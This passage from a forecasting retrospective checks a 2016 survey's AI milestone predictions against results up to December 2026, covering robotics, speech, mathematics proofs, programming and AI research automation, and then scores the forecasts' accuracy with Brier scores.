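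In one common test, the program sees one picture from each of five new classes and has to sort more pictures into those classes. Guessing would score 20%. In 2016 a leading program scored about 47%, and by 2022 a program had scored 95%.

However, the 2022 program had first trained on a large set of unlabelled pictures that included the supposedly new classes. Someone who has seen hundreds of platypuses without learning their name has a much easier task than someone who has never seen one. Read literally, the survey question allows this, since it specifies "only one labeled image" and doesn't mention unlabelled ones. But its comparison with a person meeting a platypus for the first time suggests that the classes should be entirely new to the system. Today's general models have the same problem, since their training data covers nearly every animal and household object. The 2022 program also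 chose among only five classes, which is much easier than noticing a half-hidden animal in a photograph of a riverbank. A fair test would need newly invented objects, photographed in many settings, and a group of people attempting the same task.

### A filmed scene from a new angle

The scene milestone requires a machine to build a 3D model from a short video, good enough to produce a realistic video of the same place from a substantially different angle. In the survey's example, the new video follows a different path through a house. Levermore counted the milestone as met, but his label for it, "Generate video from a photograph", describes a different task.

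The main breakthrough was the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and UC San Diego introduced in 2020. Software first works out where the camera was for each frame by matching details between frames. A small neural network then learns the colour and density of every point in the scene. To draw a pixel of a new view, the computer follows a line from the imaginary camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points. During training, it redraws the original frames and adjusts the network until the redrawn frames match the originals. In 2023 another team replaced the network with millions of fuzzy coloured blobs, which a computer can draw fast enough for live video.

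By 2023 Google researchers could produce smooth video flights through whole houses from more than a thousand photographs of each. A minute of video contains about as many images, but the researchers had taken care to cover every room. A casual video misses the backs of sofas and the corners behind doors, which leaves blurs or holes in the model. Programs that generate images can now fill these gaps with plausible guesses, which is enough because the task required a realistic video, not a perfectly accurate one. The aggregate forecast was about four years too late.

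### Transcribing speech

For speech transcription, the forecast was about right. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a network that turns speech into text, trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the web. Earlier systems had mostly learned from clean recordings and did badly on anything else. Whisper's training data included recordings made with cheap microphones, recordings with background music, and speakers with many accents.

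OpenAI compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings, including meetings and phone calls. The services that used only people had error rates a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. A professional who can replay the recording should do better than the survey's "typical human".

Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff published a more direct test in 2024. Native English speakers and several programs had to identify the words in sentences partly covered by noise. A November 2023 version of Whisper beat the listeners in every condition except recorded pub noise, where the two were about equal. OpenAI had trained that version on about five million hours (more than 500 years) of audio.

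The evidence about accents is less good. In 2020 a Stanford team found that five leading commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers, compared with 19% for white speakers. Those systems predate Whisper, and people also struggle with accents they rarely hear. A complete test of the milestone would vary both accents and noise, and compare the systems with ordinary listeners.

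### Reading aloud

Synthetic speech came close to a voice actor's much earlier than respondents expected, at least for single sentences. In December 2017, listeners rated the naturalness of Google's Tacotron 2 at 4.53 out of 5, and recordings of the professional whose voice it had learned at 4.58. When they heard the two side by side, they slightly preferred the human. In a similar test of Microsoft's NaturalSpeech in 2022, listeners no longer preferred the human.

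These were ratings, and listeners can like two recordings equally while knowing which one is human. In a 2025 study, Nadine Lavan and colleagues in London asked people directly whether voices were human. Listeners judged 58% of AI copies of real people's voices to be human, compared with 62% of real human voices and 41% of AI voices that didn't copy a particular person.

None of these tests used expert listeners, and all used short clips. A sound engineer listening to a ten-minute story has more clues, such as emphasis on the wrong word, breaths that come too regularly, or a character whose mood doesn't change with the plot. The milestone counts as not met because nobody seems to have published a test with expert listeners and longer recordings. A leading laboratory could probably have passed one by mid-2025, when the forecast probability reached 50%.

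### Folding laundry

Robots can now fold most clothes neatly, but they are still slower than people. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a two-armed system called SpeedFolding held the record at the time, folding 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with a 93% success rate. Earlier robots had managed three to six an hour. The aggregate forecast for laundry folding had already reached a 50% chance by then.

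Cloth is difficult for robots because it has no fixed shape. The camera can't see most of a crumpled shirt, and pulling one part moves the others. Most current folding robots use a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The network learns mainly from recordings of people doing the task, often by steering the robot.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reviewed the best results. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. A robot from DYNA Robotics ran for 24 hours without help and folded more than 850 napkins with 99.4% success, reportedly at 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin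 every 100 seconds, which would be 60% of human speed only if a person took about a minute per napkin.

Results have improved since then. In September the company XYZ halved its robot's time for folding a garment to about 25 seconds, with 96% success, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). The robot now plans its next movement while making the current one. It also moves quickly through the air and slows down when it grips or releases cloth, because fabric slips more at high speed. A shop employee who folds T-shirts all day probably takes 10 to 20 seconds per shirt.

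DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes a robot from the French start-up Gobano that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with 99.5% success. It folded white towels at 68% of a human worker's rate. In those 18 hours it did about as much as a person does in 12, so it could be worth buying without meeting the milestone. (Laundries have long had machines that fold towels faster than people, but someone has to feed the towels in.)

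周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that in the widest test, Memo, a robot from the American company Sunday, folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes it had never been in before. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how neatly it folded, but in an earlier company test in unfamiliar homes, reported by humanoid.guide, 99.1% of 785 folds succeeded. Blouses were the hardest, with one failure in 19. Sunday limits Memo to a "meandering pace" to avoid collisions.

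Other home robots still need human help. Weave has remote specialists step in when its folding machine gets stuck, according to eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. Physical Intelligence, which has tested its models on Weave's machines, uses the number of interventions per load as one of its main measures.

Machines can fold clothes as well as a shop employee, or nearly as well, but no public demonstration shows one doing so at the same speed across ordinary clothes. Respondents who named years gave a 90% chance of this happening within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

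### Assembling LEGO

The aggregate forecast put LEGO about three years later than laundry, although respondents who gave probabilities thought the two tasks about equally likely within ten years. To build a set, a robot has to read the pictures in the instructions, find each piece, line it up to within a fraction of a millimetre and press hard enough to join it without breaking what it has already built. The task covered "any LEGO set", which includes models with thousands of pieces, gears, string and stickers.

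Researchers have shown parts of this. In 2022 a Stanford team published a program that turns the drawings in a manual into steps a machine could follow. At Carnegie Mellon University, robot arms have built small models from ordinary bricks, but they used a tool made for gripping and twisting LEGO, and the survey ruled out specialised hardware. In September 2025 the start-up Generalist AI showed a robot with ordinary grippers copying structures of only a few bricks that a person had just built. The robot worked from these examples instead of printed instructions.

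Assembling flat-pack furniture also requires following a plan with varied parts, and Rivière and Denain place it at the earliest of their five stages of development. In the best demonstration they found, a robot positioned planks of a single type for a simple shelf, and a person put in all the screws.

No robot has met the LEGO milestone, two years after the date by which the forecast gave it a 50% chance. The task has no obvious commercial use, so the lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence that robots can't do it than it is for laundry. But companies spend heavily on robots for factory assembly, which needs many of the same skills, and those robots still struggle with unfamiliar parts.

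### Outrunning people

On 19 April 2026, two weeks short of ten years after the survey opened, a two-legged robot called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is 57:20. Lightning's average pace is equivalent to 11:57 for 5 kilometres, compared with the men's road record of 12:49.

Two-legged robots improved very fast. Cassie, from Oregon State University, took about 53 minutes to run 5 kilometres in 2021. The winner of Beijing's first robot half-marathon, in 2025, finished in 2:40:42 under remote control, and its team changed the battery three times. iRunFar (2026) reports that Honor, the phone company that built Lightning, had been making humanoid robots for only a year. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible if a laboratory could achieve it within a year, so this one may have been feasible by spring 2025.

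The race took place on real streets, but under conditions that suited robots.

| | Conditions at the 2026 race |
|---|---|
| Course | 21.1 km of road with slopes, narrow sections and near-90-degree corners, separate from the human runners |
| Preparation | Teams mapped and rehearsed the route |
| Control | Lightning steered itself; about 60% of entries were under remote control |
| Scoring | Organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 |
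| Help | Support crews followed the robots, and judges recorded battery swaps |
| Finishers | 47 of 102 teams |

The penalty for remote control decided the winner. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that another Honor robot crossed the line in 48:19 with a person steering, but the rule described in Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) raised its time to 57:59.

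Lightning also needed help during the race. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that it hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) mentions batteries that a crew can swap without shutting the robot down, but it is unclear whether the crew swapped them during the race. Both kinds of help matter less over 5 kilometres, which is less than a quarter of a half marathon.

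The roboticist Rodney Brooks called the race a publicity stunt. He pointed out that the robots couldn't run safely in a crowd and that people don't need a map of the course made in advance. These are good reasons not to treat Lightning as a generally capable machine. But the survey question was only about beating the fastest runners through city streets on two legs, and Lightning showed that a robot can do this by running four times the distance at a faster pace than the record. The aggregate forecast was about two years too late, and the simple median of ten years was almost exactly right.

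Robots learn to run mostly in simulation. A program tries millions of movements, is rewarded for moving forward without falling, and practises with different weights and surfaces until its skill carries over to a real body. Alan Fern, who helped build Cassie, told Scientific American that the recent gains came from engineering and investment, not new science. Cooling was one of the main problems. A supplier quoted in *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) said a robot's cooling system had to remove more than 2,000 watts of heat, about as much as an electric heater gives off. Honor used circulating liquid for cooling.

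In August, robots at a Beijing athletics event also beat the human records for 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*. The 100-metre winner took 8.64 seconds, almost a second less than Usain Bolt's record.

### Has robotics caught up?

Levermore concluded in 2023 that AI had advanced faster than respondents expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He had little evidence on robotics, because laundry was the only one of the three physical milestones whose simple median forecast date had passed, and that date, 5.5 years after the survey, was recent. Respondents had given both LEGO and the race even odds of being achieved within ten years.

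Robots learned to run faster than people earlier than the aggregate forecast, but they are behind the forecasts on manual tasks. The forecast date for folding laundry passed almost five years ago, and the date for assembling LEGO passed two years ago.

Rivière and Denain found the same division in commercial use. Robots already deliver food and inspect underwater pipes, while most work that involves handling objects remains in laboratories. They say this is because a 10-centimetre error does no harm when a robot is crossing a room but does when it is reaching for a glass. The exceptions are in places designed around the machine. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks varied items from warehouse shelves at close to human speed, in an area closed to people.

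Respondents had expected the opposite order, with laundry six years before the race. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, describes this as a common bias, in which people assume that a fast half-marathon must be harder for a robot than folding clothes because it is harder for them. The respondents also had a better reason to expect the race to take longer, since it required a robot to beat the best people in the world, while the laundry task required it only to match an ordinary employee.

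Robots are quickly getting better at manual tasks. The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to remain unsolved for years. Scientific American reports that a Physical Intelligence robot completed 11 within months. Its average success rate was only about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain, so a robot can demonstrate a task well before it can do it reliably. In laundry, the best speeds for crumpled or mixed clothing rose from 30–40 garments an hour in 2022 to about 140 in 2026, if XYZ's robot could keep up its 25 seconds per garment. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different clothes, but another improvement of that size would match a shop employee.

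### Truck drivers

The aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, the earliest date among the job forecasts. Unlike the milestones, the job forecasts also require machines to be cheaper than people.

Driverless trucks already carry freight for paying customers. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began running trucks with nobody at the wheel between Dallas and Houston, about 200 miles apart. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the observer didn't drive. By January 2026 its trucks had covered 250,000 miles without a human driving, and Aurora had added a route of about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. That trip takes about 15 hours, but an American truck driver may drive for only 11 hours before a long rest, so a driverless truck can finish it sooner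 than one person could. Another company, Kodiak, has run trucks with empty cabs on private roads in the Texas oil fields since late 2024. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of driverless haulage vehicles in remote mines.

These routes are among the easiest a truck driver faces. They are mostly highways in dry, sunny states, between depots where staff can refuel and inspect the truck. A driver's job can also include driving on icy mountain roads, reversing into a crowded loading bay, securing the cargo and dealing with a burst tyre.

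The safety record is also too short to show that the trucks drive more safely than people. Large trucks in the United States are involved in one or two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would almost certainly cover 250,000 miles without one. Cars provide better evidence. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 127 million miles by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, according to the company. This suggests that machines can drive better than people on familiar roads, though a loaded truck needs much more distance to stop than a car does.

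Because the forecast is about feasibility, it could be right even if almost every truck still has a driver at the end of 2027. American tractor-trailers travel nearly 200 billion miles a year, and Aurora's total by January 2026 was about a millionth of that, but such a small share doesn't show that driverless trucking is infeasible. Highway freight between depots can probably be automated already, though a few working routes don't prove that machines can do the whole job at lower cost.

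### Salespeople and surgeons

The forecast for retail salespeople doesn't reach even odds until 2031. Software can already answer questions about products and recommend a purchase, but a salesperson also fetches stock, tidies displays and helps customers try things on. The company behind a new robot called Taku says the robot can fold towels and stock shelves, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026), but a salesperson's job involves much more than that. In clothing shops, the forecast also depends partly on the laundry task. A robot that folds at two thirds of an employee's speed could still be cheaper than the employee if it worked all night, so it might help automate the job before it met the laundry milestone.

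The forecast date for surgeons is 2053, and the median chance within ten years was 5%. Most surgical robots are still instruments that a surgeon controls, but in 2025 a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human help. It succeeded every time and corrected its own mistakes, but took longer than a surgeon. Operating on a living patient is harder because of bleeding, breathing movements and unexpected anatomy, and a surgeon also has to decide whether to operate at all.

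## How did the forecasts about mathematics, programming and science turn out?

The 2016 respondents were most wrong about mathematics. Those who gave probabilities put a 5% chance on AI matching the best students in the Putnam competition within ten years, and the same chance on AI routinely proving new theorems good enough for a top journal. A program solved every problem on the December 2025 Putnam paper, and in autumn 2026 AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The forecasts for sorting and simple programming were much more accurate.

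| Milestone | Even odds in the aggregate forecast | Median chance within ten years (fixed years) | Levermore, February 2023 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 6.2 years (mid-2022) | 50% | Met | Met |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 8.2 years (mid-2024) | 50% | Met | Met |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 14.8 years (early 2031) | 20% | Not met | Disputed |
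| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 33.8 years (early 2050) | 5% | Not met | Met |
| Routinely and autonomously prove publishable theorems, including choosing them | 43.4 years (late 2059) | 5% | Not met | Disputed |

### Sorting and simple programs

The sorting milestone requires a machine to learn how to sort a list instead of being programmed to do it. In 2015 a network called the Neural GPU learned to add binary numbers of up to 20 digits and could then add numbers with 2,000 digits, so it had learned a method instead of memorising answers. Networks could do something similar for sorting only if they trained on a record of each step, but the milestone ruled out giving them "the form of the solution".

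In 2023 Gleb Rodionov and Liudmila Prokhorenkova trained networks using only unsorted lists and the correct results. After training on lists of up to 16 numbers, the networks sorted lists of 64 with few errors. Lists four times as long may not count as "much larger", but a language model can also write a program that sorts a list of any length. Its training data includes many sorting programs, so it has arguably been given the solution, though a large laboratory could remove those programs. The forecast was right to within about a year.

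OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, met the programming milestone in 2021, three years earlier than the aggregate forecast. Quicksort, the survey's example, is a poor test for Codex because many copies of it are online. OpenAI therefore wrote 164 new problems, about as hard as simple interview questions, and tested the model's programs by running them. Codex solved 29% of the problems on the first attempt and 70% when given a hundred attempts at each. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world final of the leading university programming contest, one more than the best human team.

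### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a six-hour exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with 12 problems worth ten points each. Most entrants are good at mathematics, but according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the median score is typically zero.

AI systems first did well in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for high-school students that Grace had originally proposed for the survey. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language for the programs, and one solution took three days. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked in English within the normal time limit, and each scored 35, enough for gold.

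A strong result on the Putnam followed within months, in November 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. The best student had scored 90. The problems had been online for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions. But Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) found in *Putnam-like dataset summary* that the best models also did well on 96 newly written problems of the same type.

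The December 2025 exam provided a cleaner test. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor gave the start-up each half of the exam just after it began. Its program, AxiomProver, solved eight problems before the exam ended and the other four over the following days. One solution took 518 minutes, longer than the six hours students get for the whole exam. Eight correct solutions are worth 80 points, slightly below the previous year's top human score. But the milestone does not limit computing power, and a larger laboratory could have run the same search faster. Another team soon solved all 12 problems with commercial language models that had no special training for the task.

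The milestone had therefore been met by the end of 2025, about 24 years before the aggregate forecast reached even odds.

### The theorems of autumn 2026

Research mathematics seemed much further away then. In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

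Then, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to become infinitely fast at a point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages, at a cost of several million dollars. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years.

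In October both OpenAI and Anthropic released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, when each condition can be satisfied in up to three ways. Checking every combination takes twice as long with each extra variable. According to the hypothesis, no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler versions of the refutation within days.

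On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. A square table of numbers has a determinant and a permanent, which are sums of the same products, except that half the products in the determinant have minus signs. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant quick to compute, and the new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Fortnow called this the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

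The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody could read that much, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. It confirmed that the code ran without errors, that the statement proved was the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

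### Publishable, routine and autonomous?

These results are clearly important enough for top journals, but the milestone also requires a machine to come up with such theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously".

A theorem can be publishable even when its first proof isn't. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge joked that a written version of the Riemann proof would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that it was more like 60,000. No journal would print a proof of either length. The written and formal versions of a proof can also differ. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study that found the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one.

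Other AI proofs are easier to publish. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through one October result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, within two weeks. In a separate project, First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems and graded the answers much as journal referees would. The best system solved six, according to Nature. Harvard FAS reports that reviewers judged some answers publishable with minor revisions, while others were correct but strange or clunky.

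The best evidence for "routinely" is a collection of 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% fully solve an open problem and another 27% solve special cases, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by then, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

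The model fully solved more than 200 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, or about 6%. That is far too few if "routinely" means that a machine usually succeeds. But mathematicians don't solve most of the major problems they try either, and one who publishes in top journals every year would surely count as doing so routinely. By that standard, solving that many problems in one release is easily enough.

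The same release is also the best evidence that AI did this work "autonomously". Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. The company published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other prompts contained hints. Anthropic said that Claude, without human input, found the central algorithm in its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

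But the Riemann proof was not autonomous. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of Alpöge's guidance. That may be right, but hundreds of less famous results obtained with little or no guidance are more relevant to the milestone, which doesn't require a machine to solve the hardest problem in mathematics.

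### Choosing what to prove

AI has the most trouble meeting the condition about generating theorems. People had already stated nearly all of the problems that made news in 2026, and a list of famous open problems shows which results would be worth having. Axiom points out that research also involves introducing definitions and deciding how to look at a problem, whereas contestants are given the statement and only have to prove it.

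AI systems have sometimes proved things that nobody asked for. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had told Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of a certain infinite set of points lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown this for at least 41.6% of the points. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the figure to 67.2%. The special cases in OpenAI's release are also theorems that differ from the original problems, presumably because the model found a version it could prove. Much human research produces theorems in the same way.

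In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recounts a colleague's argument that AI can't be truly creative because it has never thought of a question as good as Riemann's. He dismisses this as moving the goalposts. The survey's standard was much lower, since many mathematicians publish in top journals and almost none has posed a question of that quality.

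The theorem milestone is disputed because of this last condition. If improving a bound or finding a provable special case counts as generating a theorem, AI met the milestone in October 2026. If the machine has to choose its own research questions, no public demonstration shows one doing this routinely and producing work that top journals would want. A leading laboratory could probably build such a system within a year, by having a model propose many statements, prove what it can and select the most interesting. The selection is the least certain step. On either reading, the survey's forecast of even odds by late 2059 now looks decades too late.

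### Why researchers misjudged mathematics

The survey didn't ask respondents to explain their forecasts, but the state of the field in 2016 suggests that they saw multi-step reasoning as the obstacle. Neural networks were good at recognising patterns but poor at reasoning through many steps. The survey told respondents that one of the best-known designs had failed to learn to sort. A researcher who knew this could reasonably assume that proving theorems would require a completely new idea.

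Training data was another likely obstacle, because deep networks needed many labelled examples and no comparable data existed for advanced mathematics. Few proofs were available in a form that a computer could check. For several years, only one person besides its creator was adding code to the proof assistant Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Developers overcame both obstacles by combining language models with training on answers that a computer can check. A model trained on textbooks and papers can already attempt a problem, even if it usually fails. If it succeeds once in 50 attempts, about four of 200 attempts will be right, and a computer can find them by comparing each final answer with the known one. The developers then adjust the model to make the reasoning in those four attempts more likely, and repeat the process with many thousands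 of problems. The model gradually learns to break problems into steps, check its work and abandon an approach that isn't working, without anyone having to write out examples of good reasoning.

Checking only the final answer isn't enough for proofs, because faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Google DeepMind had its 2024 system write proofs in Lean, which accepts only valid ones. DeepSeek instead trained a second model to grade proofs written in ordinary language.

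Mathematics turned out to resemble Go, in which a program can play millions of games and always find out who won. Respondents knew how well that had worked for AlphaGo, but in 2016 no program could make a sensible first attempt at most mathematical problems, so programs had little to learn from until language models provided those attempts.

Respondents may also have relied too much on what people find difficult, as they seem to have done with robots. This can be a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver took 185 minutes on a calculus problem that the company's mathematicians considered one of the most approachable, and 165 minutes on a problem about a game that they had thought was beyond AxiomProver's ability.

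By 2019, researchers already expected AI to reach the mathematics milestones sooner. In that year's survey by Zhang and colleagues, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of success was 29.3 years earlier than in the 2016 survey for the Putnam and 11.9 years earlier for publishable theorems, even though the question was stricter. No AI system had come close to either milestone by then, so respondents were probably reacting to general progress, perhaps in language models. They still expected publishable theorems to take decades.

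People who followed the subject closely were still making similar mistakes in 2026. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that, a week before the proof, forecasters expected one in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement suggested AI would need several more years to prove it. He recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

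### The laws of a virtual world

The physics milestone requires a machine to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. In the survey's example, an agent in a game engine experiments with a ball and works out Newton's laws of motion.

Programs could already do part of this before the survey. In April 2016 Steven Brunton and two colleagues published a method called SINDy, which takes measurements of a changing system and a long list of terms that might appear in its equations, then finds a small set of those terms that explains how the measurements change. From simulated data, it recovered the three equations of the Lorenz system, a famous model of chaos. SINDy is a form of symbolic regression, which searches for a formula instead of fitting the numbers in one already chosen.

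Later programs needed less help. In 2020 a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark found equations of motion from distorted video of moving objects, so it had to work out what to measure. In 2025 researchers at Peking University presented AI-Newton, which rediscovered Newton's second law and the law of gravity from simulated mechanics experiments. But people chose the experiments, while the agent in the survey's example conducts its own.

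NewtonBench, also from 2025, comes closer in that respect. Its language-model agents choose experiments in simulated systems whose laws differ from real physics, so they can't just recall known laws. The best models found many of the simpler laws but did much worse when the systems were complicated or the measurements noisy. The agents were also told which quantities they could vary and measure, and most of the answers were ordinary formulas, not differential equations.

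The milestone is disputed because "virtual world" could mean almost any simulation. If a simulated Lorenz system counts, the task was feasible before the survey. If the machine has to explore something like a game, decide what to measure and design its own experiments, nobody seems to have shown all of these steps together. A current model that can write code could probably do it in a simple world. Respondents who named years gave the milestone a 50% chance within ten years, which may well be about right for the stricter version.

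### The job of AI researcher

Respondents expected AI to take longer to replace AI researchers than workers in the other three jobs they judged. Their simple median was 50 years for a 50% chance of this happening, and their median chance of it happening within ten years was 0%. The ten-year forecast was right, since AI can't yet replace AI researchers, though AI already does a good deal of their work.

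In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The tasks that were easiest to hand over probably came first, so the remaining 74% may take longer.

Deciding which experiments to run is one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI does this, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they were only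 about a third as efficient as the best experts then.

The eight tasks are a small sample and leave out parts of a researcher's job, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, training junior colleagues and persuading others to fund the work. The job forecast also requires machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Still, the simple median forecast gives a 50% chance of this by 2066, and that date would be about right only if AI improved far more slowly than it did in 2026.

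## How accurate were the forecasts taken together?

Overall, the ten-year forecasts were about as accurate as giving every milestone a 50% chance. Respondents who gave probabilities expected about 13 of the 32 milestones to be feasible by mid-2026. AI clearly reached 14, and five more are disputed. But respondents were poor at predicting which milestones AI would reach. The median probabilities they gave averaged 45% for the milestones AI reached and 42% for those it clearly didn't.

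### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a set of probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

For example, the median forecast was a 65% chance that machines would transcribe noisy speech within ten years, and they did. That forecast scores (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225. If machines had failed, it would have scored 0.65² = 0.4225.

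A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks a random number between 0% and 100% each time averages 0.33. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A 90% forecast scores 0.81 if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds.

For comparison, *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects published scores from forecasting contests, including 0.096 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.121 for the general public. Most questions in those contests are about the near future, so these scores should be much better than those of a ten-year technology forecast.

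### Scorings before the ten-year mark

Zhang and colleagues made the first check, using 1 January 2022 as the cut-off. The forecast probabilities for that date added up to 3.92 milestones, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. The researchers counted two as achieved, poker and Atari, which was not significantly fewer than forecast.

Their tables of 2016 forecasts cover only 20 of the 32 milestones, so the forecast of 3.92 probably refers to those 20. Two more of these, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects and writing simple Python programs, also had public results by the end of 2021. Counting them brings the total to four, almost exactly as forecast.

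Levermore scored the forecasts for all 32 milestones in early 2023, using the answers of respondents who had named years. He compared public results up to February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, to allow for the one-year period in the survey's definition of "feasible". He estimated that respondents had expected about nine milestones to be met, counted ten that were, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21.

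He also scored altered versions of the forecasts. Making every date 1.5 times later raised the score to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and making every date 1.5 times sooner raised it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts between tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that respondents had been about right on the overall pace and had some idea of which areas would progress fastest.

Both conclusions are weaker than those numbers suggest. Levermore rounded each probability down to the last one whose forecast date had passed. The forecast for Python programming was 10% at 3 years and 50% at 10 years, so he counted it as 10% at 5.5 years, while a straight line between the two points gives 24%. Using straight lines throughout gives a main score of 0.22, so the rounding hardly affected it, though Levermore thought it unfairly penalised respondents.

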